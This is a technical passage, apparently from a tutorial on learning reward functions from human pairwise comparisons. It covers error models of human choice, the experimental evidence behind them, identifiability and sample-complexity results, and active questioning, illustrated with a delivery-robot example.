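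When people face the same pair twice, the fixed-accuracy model predicts that they change their answers equally often on every pair. An experimenter can check this without knowing anyone's utilities. A value-gap model predicts that people change their answers mostly on pairs whose options are close in value. Repeating a choice doesn't reveal a mistake that the person makes both times.

### The same gamble, offered many times

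In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee offered gambles for real money to ten Harvard students and five National Guardsmen. They showed each player a hand of poker dice, told them the odds of beating it and named a prize. A player who took the gamble rolled five dice and won the prize if the roll beat the hand, but lost five cents if it didn't. According to *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964), which calls this perhaps the first laboratory measurement of utility, Mosteller and Nogee repeated each offer several times to find out how often the player accepted it.

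A player who cares only about the average payoff, and who beats a particular hand one time in three, breaks even when the prize is ten cents. With a fixed accuracy of 85%, the player would accept the bet 15% of the time at every prize below ten cents and 85% at every prize above it. In a value-gap model, the acceptance rate would rise gradually with the prize, passing through 50% at ten cents.

Mosteller and Nogee expected players to accept a gamble more often as its prize rose. They defined a player as indifferent at the prize the player accepted half the time, an idea from Thurstone, and used those prizes to draw each player's utility curve for money. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, they concluded that preferences come in degrees and that people are less consistent than the standard theory of rational choice assumes. They drew a curve for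 everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. When they used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles, the predictions went in the right direction but were "not so good as might be hoped".

A gradual climb isn't conclusive evidence for value-gap errors, because a player's preferences may have changed during the experiment, which ran from February to May 1949. If a player never erred but insisted on eight cents in some weeks and twelve in others, the acceptance rate pooled over the four months would also climb gradually as the offer rose.

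### Constant errors against errors that shrink

Two 1994 studies of how people choose between gambles made different assumptions about error. David Harless and Colin Camerer assumed that everyone errs with the same probability on every pair. John Hey and Chris Orme assumed that people misjudge the difference in value between two gambles by a normally distributed amount, so they err less often when the difference is large. *Which Error Story is Best?* (Carbone and Hey, 1999) tested both assumptions on data from Hey and Orme's experiment. In Hey and Orme's experiment, 80 people chose between 100 pairs of gambles, then faced the same pairs again several days later in a new order with left and right swapped. In each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the chosen gamble for money.

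Carbone and Hey needed utilities to tell which answers were mistakes. They fitted each of nine theories separately to each person's answers, once with each kind of error, because economists disagree about how people value gambles. The table gives the results for four of the theories on the first occasion.

| Theory of how people value a gamble | People for whom a constant error rate fits better | People for whom value-gap errors fit better |
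|---|---|---|
| By its average payoff | 52 | 28 |
| By its average utility | 31 | 49 |
| By average utility, adjusted for regret about the gamble they turned down | 20 | 60 |
| By average utility, with distorted probabilities | 56 | 24 |

Which error model fits best depends on the theory of how people value gambles. The result in the first row makes sense because few people value gambles purely by their average payoff. A cautious person will often turn down a gamble with a much higher average payoff, and the value-gap model assigns a low probability to such a large "mistake". The constant-rate model gives it the same probability as any other mistake. Wilde and colleagues argued that a constant rate would similarly tolerate choices that a robot's owner makes for reasons the learner doesn't know about.

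Carbone and Hey also ranked all 18 combinations of theory and error model for each person, with a penalty for extra parameters. A constant error rate was part of the top combination for 60 of the 80 people on the first occasion and 56 on the second, but for only 49 when the ranking used all 200 answers. The decline suggests that the constant rate did well partly because it fit noise in a small number of answers.

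The scoring also slightly favored the constant-rate model. Participants could say they were indifferent, and Carbone and Hey usually counted that answer as a mistake under this model. They gave it the same probability as choosing the wrong gamble, so the probabilities of the three answers added up to more than 1. But the constant-rate model is hard to fit, and they acknowledge that their program may have missed its best fit.

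They concluded that no single error model suits everyone. Using all 200 answers, they found that the value-gap error model ranked significantly higher for 32 people and the constant-rate model for 21. Chance would produce about four such results in total at that significance level. The test exaggerates how clearly people differ, because it treats the nine theories as independent evidence even though they were all fitted to the same answers. Still, it would be surprising if people were all alike in this respect, and a robot maker who picks one error model for every owner is taking a risk.

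Error rates could also plausibly be constant because people think longer about close pairs. Carbone and Hey discuss a theory by Steven Shugan in which people keep comparing two options until they are confident enough to choose, which could make them about equally accurate on all pairs. Carbone and Hey object that a person would have to know the value gap to decide how long to think, and would then already know the answer. The objection seems too strong, since a person can stop once one option looks clearly ahead. But a person who stops that way will still be misled more often on close pairs, so the extra thinking only weakens the effect of the value gap.

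### Scaling the odds down

Experiments can distinguish the logistic model from a constant error rate by shrinking the value gap between two gambles without changing which is better. Suppose a person can have £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. Dividing both probabilities by four gives a choice between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £40. If people value gambles by average utility, this also divides the value gap by four. A person who takes the certain £30 in 80% of trials should then choose the £30 gamble in only 59% of trials under the logistic model, but still in 80% under a constant error rate.

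Many people switch to preferring the £40 gamble, a pattern called the common ratio effect. Neither error model can produce a majority for the worse gamble, so explaining the effect also requires changing the theory of preferences. Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, used data on this effect to test six assumptions about choice errors. Two held up, one for pooled data and one for individuals. None of the assumptions about how people differ survived, although the analysis of pooled data depends on them for its power.

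Later work on gambles has mostly found evidence against a constant error rate on its own, but the plain value-gap model overestimates how often people choose a gamble that is worse in every respect. In *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) compared both models with a third, in which a person's preferences fluctuate from one choice to the next. They tested the models in various combinations on two samples of 46 people.

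The fluctuating-preference model gives zero probability to choosing a gamble that is worse in every respect, because no taste for risk would favor it. This is nearly right, but people do occasionally choose such a gamble, and a single slip would rule out the whole model. Adding a small constant lapse rate fixes this, and that combination fitted best in the study by Loomes and colleagues. For the delivery robot, this means using the formula that divides the value gap by the feature distance and allowing for an occasional wrong button press on pairs like A.

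### Shapes that are easier to compare when they are alike

We can't learn much about feature distance from gambles, because nobody agrees on which features people compare. In 1969 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Edward Russo instead asked people which of two shapes had the larger area. This is the rectangle experiment that He and Natenzon cite. For a given difference in area, people were more accurate when the shapes were alike.

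A 10 by 10.4 rectangle and a 5 by 20.8 rectangle both have an area of 104, but the first is easier to compare with a 10 by 10 square. Someone comparing those two only has to notice that one side is slightly longer. To compare the second rectangle with the square, they have to weigh a large loss of width against a large gain in height. Like pairs B and C, these comparisons have equal gaps but very different feature distances.

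This result supports dividing by distance and is evidence against the similarity noise that Li and colleagues simulate. It also has the unusual advantage that the experimenter can measure an area and so knows which answers are wrong. But judging an area differs from having a preference, and the result doesn't extend to differences too small to see.

In 1955 the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes offered seven music students gambles with classical records as prizes, to measure how much they valued each record. The students so often made circular choices (A over B, B over C, and C over A) that it was hard to rank the records. Moscati thinks this was probably because most of the students found the records too similar. This probably means similar in value, since two recordings can be worth about the same to a listener while having little else in common. If so, the experiment is evidence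 that close values cause errors, but it doesn't show whether similar features do.

### Differences in taste that look like difficulty

Researchers rarely get enough answers from one person to estimate how often that person would choose each option, so they usually pool the answers of many people. As in the KitKat example, differences in taste between people can then look like difficulty in choosing, especially when some options are alike.

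Suppose a hundred robot owners each know which route they prefer and always choose it. Routes X and Y use the same quick corridor, but X is slightly faster and stays slightly farther from people. Route Z is a wide detour. All hundred owners choose X over Y. They disagree about the detour, so 55 choose Y over Z and 57 choose X over Z. A researcher who treated these figures as one person's choice probabilities would conclude that the person finds X and Y very easy to compare and X and Z hard to compare.

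The imitation is so good because people tend to agree about similar options. When two routes differ only slightly and one is better on both features, people prefer the same route even if their tastes differ. Dissimilar options usually involve a trade-off, and people who weight the features differently may choose different options.

Pooled choices can still reveal something, because even a crowd with varied tastes has to obey a rule. If nobody makes mistakes, an owner who chooses X over Y and Y over Z also chooses X over Z. The owners who choose Z over X must therefore have made at least one of the other two choices the other way round, which gives

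$$P(X \text{ over } Z) \;\ge\; P(X \text{ over } Y) + P(Y \text{ over } Z) - 1$$

The same limit applies to any mixture of people who make mistakes but individually obey the strong rule. For the KitKat figures, the limit is 0.84 + 0.58 − 1 = 0.42, well below the actual 0.61.

Si applied this kind of test to the full data from two experiments. In John Clithero's snack experiment, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, Ekta Prashnani and colleagues distorted each of 40 images in 15 ways. They showed people two versions at a time and asked which looked more like the original, collecting 40 answers for each of 4,800 pairs. They fitted a logistic curve to the answers, giving each image a single score, much as developers do with a reward model for chatbot replies.

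The table shows how often pairwise choices among three options broke each rule. The last column gives the failure rate Si calculates for choice shares picked at random.

| Rule | Snacks | Images | Random shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rule, implied by errors that depend only on value | 41.8% | 29.8% | 75% |
| Moderate rule, implied by dividing by distance | 10.7% | 3.4% | 50% |
| Weak rule | 4.0% | 0.9% | 25% |
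| Mixture of people who each obey the strong rule | 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

The last row shows that differences in taste or perception can explain nearly everything without the moderate utility model. A researcher who ignored differences between people would see the first two rows as good evidence for that model. The mixture also does well on larger sets. With five snacks at a time, 58% of sets break the moderate rule and none break the limits on a mixture. Si concludes that differences between people explain the data better than difficulty does.

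That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because a mixture is very hard to rule out with so few answers. If all 31 people in the snack experiment had tossed a coin for every choice, every share would have been close to one half and the limit close to zero. On average, fewer than one of the 680 sets of three snacks would have broken the limit. The same coin tosses would have broken the strong rule about three times in four, because chance puts each share a little above or below one half. So a high figure in the first row and a zero in the last can come from noise alone.

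One of Si's examples may be noise of this kind. The pooled answers form a cycle in which M&M's beat fruit snacks, fruit snacks beat Reese's, and Reese's beat M&M's, each with 58% of the vote. Among 31 people, 58% is a vote of 18 to 13, and 31 flips of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly nearly half the time.

A separate part of Clithero's experiment gives better evidence for differences in taste. The same 31 people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Twenty-six of them never changed their answer about fruit snacks or about M&M's. Of those 26, nine always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the reverse preferences. Pooling answers from people who disagree this firmly can easily break the strong rule.

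These repeated answers also help estimate a fixed error rate. If people answered each question correctly with probability 0.85, only about one of the 31 people would give twenty such consistent answers. For 26 of them to do so, the error rate would have to be about 1%, far below the 8 to 18% implied by the changed answers about gambles. The true rate could be higher, because people may have remembered their earlier answers. Still, most people know whether they like M&M's, so an error rate measured on gambles is a poor estimate of how often they get that question wrong.

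Pooling could even affect the experiment with shapes. If some people consistently overestimate the area of tall rectangles and others overestimate the area of wide ones, each person might give the same answer every time, but the group would be less accurate on unlike shapes. The only reliable way to distinguish this from a real effect of similarity is to ask the same person the same question many times.

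### Choices between robot behaviours

When people compare short clips of robot behaviour, researchers also have to decide how to value each clip. Christiano and colleagues added up the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this sum the partial return and argue that people judge clips on a different basis.

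In one of their examples, a car speeds toward a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. In a second clip, a car scrapes the wall while escaping from a crash. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people compare the clips by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When the outcome of each action is certain,

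$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

where $V$ is the total reward the robot could still earn by acting perfectly from that point on.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips both start with the robot ten steps away. In the first clip, it takes two steps toward the goal and ends eight steps away, so the clip's regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In the second, it takes two steps away from the goal and ends twelve steps away, so the regret is 4. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. A logistic model based on regret predicts that people choose the first clip 98% of the time.

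Knox and colleagues collected people's preferences between clips from a grid world, a simple simulated task in which a robot moves from square to square. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did. Robots trained on rewards inferred with the regret model also behaved more as people wanted.

The choice of statistic affects measured error rates because it determines which pairs count as close. A learner that uses partial return would treat the two clips as a tie and predict random answers, but people would choose the same clip almost every time. In the car example, the learner would record a mistake whenever someone preferred the scrape to the crash. These apparent mistakes would depend on the clips' features, especially where each one ended, so they would look like feature-dependent error even if people were following a value-gap model based on regret.

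The regret model assumes that people can recognise good behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. It also assumes that people judge decisions instead of results, so they would mark down a robot for buying a lottery ticket even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or screen design can influence which they do. If so, two experimenters could show people the same clips and find different error rates because they explained the task differently.

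### Mistakes without a known right answer

All these experiments on preferences face a problem that Carbone and Hey describe. To be sure they had the right model of errors, they would need to know people's true preferences, but they could only infer those from choices that contain errors. They therefore had to fit the preferences and the errors together. Under a wrong theory of value, choices that match people's true preferences can look like errors, as in the clip of the car, while a flexible theory can fit real errors as if they were preferences.

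Repeating questions reveals only the mistakes that vary from one time to the next. Experimenters can avoid this problem by asking questions that have a right answer. Tversky and Russo did this with areas. Si describes a more recent example in which Benjamin Enke and Cassidy Shubatt asked people which of two lotteries had the higher average payoff, rather than which they preferred. Among pairs with the same difference in average payoff, a higher error rate shows that a pair is harder to compare. But working out an average is arithmetic, and someone who does it badly may still know which lottery they want.

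## How much of the weight vector each model reveals

The pattern of a person's errors also limits what a learner can find out, no matter how many times the person answers the same questions. Suppose the delivery robot's owner answers each question so many times that the learner knows exactly how often the owner picks each route. If the owner never errs or has a fixed accuracy, that frequency depends only on the sign of the value gap. In the logistic model, it also depends on the size of the gap.

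In one pair of otherwise equal routes, one route saves a unit of time. In a second such pair, one route stays a unit farther from people. With the true weights and $\beta = 5$, the product $\beta w$ is (3, 4).

| Feature difference | Right answers, fixed accuracy | Right answers, logistic | Log-odds, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 85% | 95.3% | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 85% | 98.2% | 4 |

The log-odds give the ratio 3 to 4, so a learner that knows the curve is logistic can work out the true angle of 53 degrees from these two pairs. Under fixed accuracy, the learner can tell only that both weights are positive, so the angle could be anything between 0 and 90 degrees.

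The fixed-accuracy learner can catch up by asking about other pairs. In a pair with difference $(1, -r)$, the first route saves one unit of time but passes $r$ units closer to people. The owner mostly chooses the first route when $r$ is below 0.75 and the second when it is above. This switching point equals $w_1/w_2$, the most distance the owner would give up to save one unit of time. With more features, the learner can compare each of the others with distance in the same way and so recover the direction of the whole weight vector. This works for any error pattern, as long as the owner is right more than half the time on every pair.

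But the method needs pairs arbitrarily close to every switching point, on both sides. If the robot has only the fast, middle and wide routes, it can ask about only three pairs. The majority answers place the angle between 45 and 56 degrees, and repeating the questions doesn't narrow that range. Under the logistic model, the same routes are enough to find $\beta w$. The owner chooses the middle route over the wide one 62% of the time and the wide one over the fast one 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 0.5 and 2. These give two equations whose only solution is $\beta w = (3, 4)$.

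### Rankings and strengths

Measuring the value of one feature in units of another requires options that come in adjustable amounts. In many robot-learning problems, the learner instead has to find a separate reward for every possible move. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out how much ambiguity about those rewards remains after unlimited data of various kinds.

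If answers follow the logistic model with a known $\beta$, comparisons between clips of behaviour determine the reward of every possible move exactly. For example, an empty clip has a total reward of zero, so the log-odds of preferring a single move to it are $\beta$ times the reward for that move.

If the person never errs, the learner gets only a ranking of the clips, which economists call ordinal information. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes that ranking, and in some tasks neither does any other change that preserves the order of the rewards and leaves zeros at zero. Noisy answers can reveal more than perfect ones when the error rate depends on how similar the clips are, because the errors then give evidence about the relative sizes of the gaps between clips, which economists call cardinal information.

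A ranking is enough to choose between guaranteed outcomes, but not to decide whether to take a risk. Knox and colleagues prove this with an example in which a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. If the prize is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize is 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the safe action is better. In both cases, someone who compares the three outcomes without error ranks the prize first, the safe outcome second and the loss third, so the robot can't learn which action to take from any number of these comparisons.

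With logistic errors, the two cases do produce different error rates, but the difference can be hard to detect. With $\beta = 1$, the person wrongly chooses the safe outcome over the prize once in about 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and once in about 8,000 if it is 9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the person chooses the prize 75% of the time if it is 11 and 71% if it is 9. Even then, the learner would need over a thousand answers to tell the cases apart with 95% confidence.

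Asking whether the person prefers the gamble to the safe outcome would be much quicker. Skalse and colleagues show that error-free preferences between gambles do reveal the relative sizes of the total rewards. Error-free answers are similarly informative if people judge clips by regret instead of total reward. People then compare the quality of the decisions, so they prefer a clip of the risky action to a clip of the safe one when the prize is 11, even if the risky clip ends in the loss. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind identify the best behaviour, with or without errors.

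Even with noisy answers, comparisons of total reward can't reveal everything about the reward. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and a learner compares clips of equal length. Adding two points to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount, so the person's answers stay the same under every error model based on total reward. But the robot would then earn a point per step, so it would do best by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues report that this ambiguity caused serious problems in their experiments.

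The number of steps is a feature that has the same value for both clips in every pair, so no answer gives information about its weight. Skalse and colleagues avoid this problem because they allow comparisons between clips of different lengths.

### Strength depends on the assumed curve

Skalse and colleagues themselves point out that the main weakness of the logistic result is that many other kinds of noise carry no cardinal information. Unlimited data shows how often each option in a pair is chosen, but converting that frequency into a value gap requires knowing the curve that relates the two.

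A small error in the curve can change which route looks best. Suppose the owner chooses correctly 95.3% and 98.2% of the time on the two simple pairs, but 3% of the answers are lapses in which the owner picks at random. The log-odds outside the lapses are then 3.4 and 5.8, instead of the 3 and 4 we would get by ignoring them. The angle is therefore 60 degrees instead of 53, which makes the wide route best instead of the middle one. Even unlimited answers to the same two pairs wouldn't let us tell which angle is right.

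Fluctuating weights cause a different mistake. If accuracy depends on the value gap divided by the feature distance, a saving of two units of time is chosen as often as a saving of one. A learner that asks about (2, 0) and (0, 1) and assumes plain logistic errors would estimate a unit of time at half its true value and place the angle at 69 degrees.

The objection is serious because nobody knows the exact curve for a real person. A learner that assumes only that accuracy rises with the gap can still conclude from the rates of 95.3% and 98.2% that the second weight is larger than the first. It can find out how much larger by looking for the pairs where the majority choice switches. The logistic curve is most useful when such pairs are missing, but that is also when the learner's estimate depends most on the curve being right.

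### Learning from pairs that someone else picked

Real learners get a limited number of answers and often can't choose the questions. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies how many answers a learner needs to predict which option is better in new pairs from the same source, and how many it needs to estimate the weights themselves. Any guarantee must hold for every source of pairs, since the learner doesn't know what it will see.

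Prediction is easy if the person never errs. To mispredict at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new pairs, with a probability of failure of at most $\delta$, the learner needs a number of answers of order

$$\frac{m + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. A simple count explains the form of this bound. Take a million candidate weight vectors, and suppose some of them mispredict more than 5% of pairs. Each of these bad candidates agrees with a random answer less than 95% of the time, so the probability that it agrees with all of $n$ answers is below $0.95^n$. After 328 answers, the chance that even one bad candidate survives is below 5%.

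This guarantee can fail when answers are noisy. Ge and colleagues prove that no learner can always predict well from a reasonable number of answers if the person's accuracy falls smoothly to one half as the value gap shrinks to zero, as it does with both the logistic and the normal curve. The proof uses a source that keeps showing the same pair, with options so close that the answers are almost coin flips.

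For example, a pair might have a feature difference of (0.004, −0.002), a hundredth of pair B's. With $\beta = 5$, the owner chooses the better route 50.1% of the time, and the learner would need about 680,000 answers for a 95% chance that the majority favours the better route. Under fixed accuracy at 85%, five answers would be enough. The source can make the pair arbitrarily close, and the required number of answers grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$.

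The theorem counts every wrong prediction equally, however small the loss, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Getting that pair wrong would leave the owner worse off by 0.0008, which hardly anyone would notice. The proof also needs a source that concentrates its pairs near ties.

Ge and colleagues get a positive result by requiring that only a small share of the source's pairs fall near any tie, a form of the Tsybakov noise condition. For example, if the value gaps of the owner's pairs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 5$, the owner is less than 60% accurate on only about 8% of them. Under this condition, a learner can predict well with a number of answers that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ instead of exponentially.

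When someone else chooses the pairs, the learner can fail to estimate the weights even if the person never errs. Suppose the features are all things the person likes, and the source shows only pairs in which one option is better on every feature, as in pair A. The learner can then predict every answer perfectly before seeing any. But someone who cares only about time and someone who cares only about distance give identical answers, so no estimate of the weights can be close to both.

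With logistic errors, however, the frequency of mistakes on the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the start of the section reveals the ratio of the weights, even though the correct answers are equally predictable because neither pair requires a trade-off. Ge and colleagues note that this goes against the usual intuition that noise makes learning harder. Learning the ratio this way takes many answers, though, because mistakes on easy pairs are rare. After a thousand answers to each pair, the estimated angle would still typically be off by about 2 degrees.

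### A guarantee that relies on the logistic curve

A learner that can rely on the logistic model has a general guarantee. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider the weight vector $\hat w$ that makes the observed answers most probable. They fold $\beta$ into the weights and put a limit on the size of the weights and features. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

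$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((\hat w - w)\cdot d_i\big)^2} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{m+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. The left side is the typical error in the estimated value gap, averaged over the pairs in the data. Halving it takes about four times as many answers.

The estimated weights can be far off even when the errors in those gaps are small. If every pair has the difference (1, 1), the learner can tell that the two weights add up to 7, but (3, 4) and (7, 0) fit equally well. If half the pairs have the difference (1, −1) instead, the learner can also tell the difference between the weights, and the left side equals the ordinary distance between the estimated and true weights. In general, the bound limits the error in the weights only if the pairs vary enough in every direction.

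Poor coverage can also lead the robot to choose badly. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which a learner picks the option with the highest estimated score and loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers it has. An option that rarely appears in the data can get a very high score by chance, and the learner will then tend to pick it. Their pessimistic method fixes this by lowering the scores of options that the data covers poorly. If the data covers the good options reasonably well, the expected loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

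Ge and colleagues extend the error bound to other known curves that meet a condition on their shape. They also note that the bound becomes useless as the options in every pair get closer together, because the feature differences then carry hardly any information.

### Letting the learner pick the pairs

A learner that chooses which pairs to ask about can avoid uninformative ones. Ge and colleagues show that it can then always estimate the weights efficiently from error-free answers. Their method searches along one axis of the weight space at a time, and each question cuts the remaining range roughly in half. It needs on the order of $m\ln(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions, where $\varepsilon$ is now the allowed distance between the estimated and true weights. With ten features whose weights add up to 1, about 45 questions bring the estimate within 0.1 of the true weights.

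If the person makes mistakes, the same method repeats each question and follows the majority. When the vote is too close, the learner concludes that the true weights lie near the boundary of that question and stops searching along that axis. The number of repetitions must be at least of order

$$\frac{1}{\left(p_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2}$$

where $p_0$ is the person's accuracy when the true weights are about as far from the boundary as the allowed error on one axis. In the example with ten features and a logistic curve with $\beta = 1$, $p_0$ is 0.508 and the expression equals about 14,400. The proof then multiplies this by further factors. No robot's owner will answer the same question that often.

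The required total still grows only as a power of $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$, so Ge and colleagues count the method as efficient. Their claim that their bound is much better than the one for pairs the learner didn't choose is doubtful, because their own formula requires repeating each question on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ times. When the pairs are varied, the bound of Zhu and colleagues requires about that many answers in total. Under the logistic model, the advantage of picking the pairs is that the learner can make sure they are varied.

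### Closing in on one angle

Repeating one question thousands of times is wasteful, since the learner could ask a slightly different question each time. With two features, the learner can choose a pair whose boundary lies at any angle. The answer indicates whether the true angle is above or below that boundary.

Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* describes a method for this that allows for mistakes. The learner starts with equal probability on every angle and asks about the median, the angle with half the probability on each side. It then raises the probability of the angles that agree with the answer and lowers the rest, as in the fixed-accuracy model, and asks about the new median.

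Suppose the owner's accuracy is 85% and the true angle is 53 degrees. The learner first asks about 45 degrees, and the owner correctly answers "above", which moves the median to 63.5 degrees. The owner then mistakenly answers "above" again, which moves the median to 74.4. Three correct answers of "below" bring it to 68.0, then 64.2, then 55.0. The deterministic learner in the earlier example never recovered from a similar mistake.

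Castro and Nowak know of no proof of how fast this simple version converges. Burnashev and Zigangirov proved a bound for a variant that only asks about points on a grid. If the person's accuracy is always at least $\tfrac12 + c$, the average error after $n$ answers is at most

$$\sqrt{2}\,e^{-nc^2/2}$$

as a fraction of the starting range. At 85% accuracy, $c$ is 0.35 and the bound halves every 11 or 12 answers. On a range of 90 degrees, it is 0.28 degrees after 100 answers and 0.0006 degrees after 200. After 20 answers it is still 37 degrees, so it promises almost nothing to a robot that asks only 20 questions, although Castro and Nowak say the method works very well in practice.

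This speed depends on accuracy staying above one half by a fixed margin, however close the question is to a tie. For pairs with a feature distance of 1, the value gap is the sine of the angle between the true weights and the boundary. Near a tie, the sine is almost equal to the angle, so under the logistic model the margin above one half shrinks roughly in proportion to the angle. The learner therefore gets less information from each answer as its questions improve. The same happens if the model divides the gap by the feature distance.

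Castro and Nowak describe both cases with a single number, $\kappa$. If $x$ is the boundary in the question and $\theta$ is the true angle, the accuracy near the tie exceeds one half by roughly a constant times

$$|x-\theta|^{\kappa-1}$$

Fixed accuracy corresponds to $\kappa = 1$, and the logistic and normal curves to $\kappa = 2$. Castro and Nowak measure success by the excess risk, which is how much more often the learner mispredicts an answer than it would if it knew the true angle. For $\kappa$ above 1, the excess risk can't fall faster than $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-2)}$ when the learner picks its questions, or $n^{-\kappa/(2\kappa-1)}$ when the questions are random. With $\kappa = 2$, these rates are $n^{-1}$ and $n^{-2/3}$. Known methods achieve both rates, apart from a logarithmic factor when the learner picks its questions.

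The excess risk behaves like the error in the angle raised to the power $\kappa$, which gives these rates for the angle itself:

| Accuracy near a tie | Learner picks the questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps, as with a fixed error rate ($\kappa = 1$) | exponential in $n$ | $n^{-1}$ |
| Falls steadily to one half, as in the logistic model ($\kappa = 2$) | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |

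The rates in the last column are for a learner that doesn't know the exact shape of the curve. If the learner knows that the curve is logistic, varied random pairs also give a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, by the bound of Zhu and colleagues. This is the same exponent that the learner gets by choosing its questions without knowing the exact curve.

The difference between the two rows is also large in practice. With logistic errors, $\beta = 5$ and pairs with a feature distance of 1, even an ideal method has a typical error of about 2.3 degrees after 100 answers and 1.6 degrees after 200. In the example with three routes, the middle route stops being the best about 3 degrees above the true angle, so 100 answers might not be enough to choose it reliably, though choosing the wide route instead loses only 0.1.

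Castro and Nowak consider $\kappa = 2$ the most likely case in practice, because small random errors in the features smooth out any sudden jump in accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a person whose sense of value wavers slightly, so the exponential rate is probably too optimistic for questions about preferences. Choosing the questions still helps, as *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* had already proved for noise that approaches a fair coin flip near the threshold.

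### Asking how much better

A learner that wants to know the strength of a preference can simply ask for it. In the scale feedback that Wilde and colleagues proposed in 2021, the person moves a slider toward the option they prefer, and moves it farther the more they prefer it. The slider runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no preference. In their model, a person who makes no mistakes sets it to

$$\psi = \frac{w \cdot d}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

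where $\delta$ is the largest value gap between any two options, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap at which the person moves the slider all the way. Any larger preference also gets a 1 or −1.

Suppose the robot's owner uses the slider on the three routes with $\alpha = 1$. The largest gap is 0.5, between the middle and fast routes. The owner moves the slider 0.2 toward the middle route when comparing it with the wide one, and 0.8 toward the wide route when comparing it with the fast one. The second gap must therefore be four times the first:

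$$-2w_1 + 2w_2 = 4\,(1.5w_1 - w_2)$$

This simplifies to $w_2 = \tfrac{4}{3}w_1$, which gives the true angle of 53 degrees. The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or $\delta$, because they cancel. Choices between the same routes would only have narrowed the angle to between 45 and 56 degrees.

A choice confines the weights to one side of a boundary, while an exact slider position gives an equation the weights must satisfy. Wilde and colleagues prove that when a person answers the same questions without mistakes, the worst-case remaining error is never larger with the slider than with choices.

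They also simulated people who placed the slider slightly inaccurately in a driving task with ten features, and compared the slider with choices that included an "about equal" option. They measured the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 for a perfect estimate. After 20 well-chosen questions, the cosine averaged 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with choices. When the questions were random, the slider raised it from 0.64 to 0.75.

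A cosine of 0.86 is still an angle of about 31 degrees. Yet with the well-chosen questions, the robot's best trajectory under the estimated weights earned almost all of the possible reward with the slider and 97% of it with choices.

The benefit was less clear with real people. In two studies with 18 and 14 participants, a robot learned how each person wanted it to serve a drink. After ten questions, the slider data predicted further answers significantly better than the choice data did, but those answers also came from a slider, which may have favoured the slider data. Participants did not rate the robot's behaviour significantly higher when it had learned from the slider, and they found choices slightly easier to give.

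Using the slider also requires assuming that people move it in proportion to the value gap and use the same scale throughout. Based on pilot trials, Wilde and colleagues set the standard deviation of the slider errors at 0.35 for real people, compared with 0.1 in the simulations. With the larger value, someone who meant to move the slider to 0.2 would end up on the wrong side of the middle about a quarter of the time. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that such a high value may mean their model of how people use the slider is inaccurate.

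## Which pairs to ask about under each model

Most learners collect plain choices instead of slider positions, so they need to pick their pairs well. Whether near-ties are worth asking about depends on the error model. If a person is right 85% of the time on every pair, a near-tie is as good a question as any other. If errors become more common as the value gap shrinks, the answer to a near-tie may be little better than chance.

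To compare the models, we can calculate how much information the learner should expect from one answer. The calculation uses entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome is. For an event with probability $P$, it is

$$H(P) = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

which is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Suppose the learner has two equally likely candidate weight vectors. The person picks the first option with probability $P_1$ if one candidate is true and $P_2$ if the other is. The expected information is

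$$I = H\!\left(\frac{P_1+P_2}{2}\right) - \frac{H(P_1)+H(P_2)}{2}$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the weights, because the person sometimes errs.

If the candidates disagree about which option is better, with value gaps of equal size and opposite sign, the learner considers both answers equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. With a fixed accuracy of 0.85, the second term is 0.61 bits, and the answer provides 0.39 bits whatever the size of the gaps. In the logistic model with $\beta = 5$, the answer provides about 0.03 bits if the gaps are 0.08 and −0.08, but 0.99 bits if they are 1.4 and −1.4.

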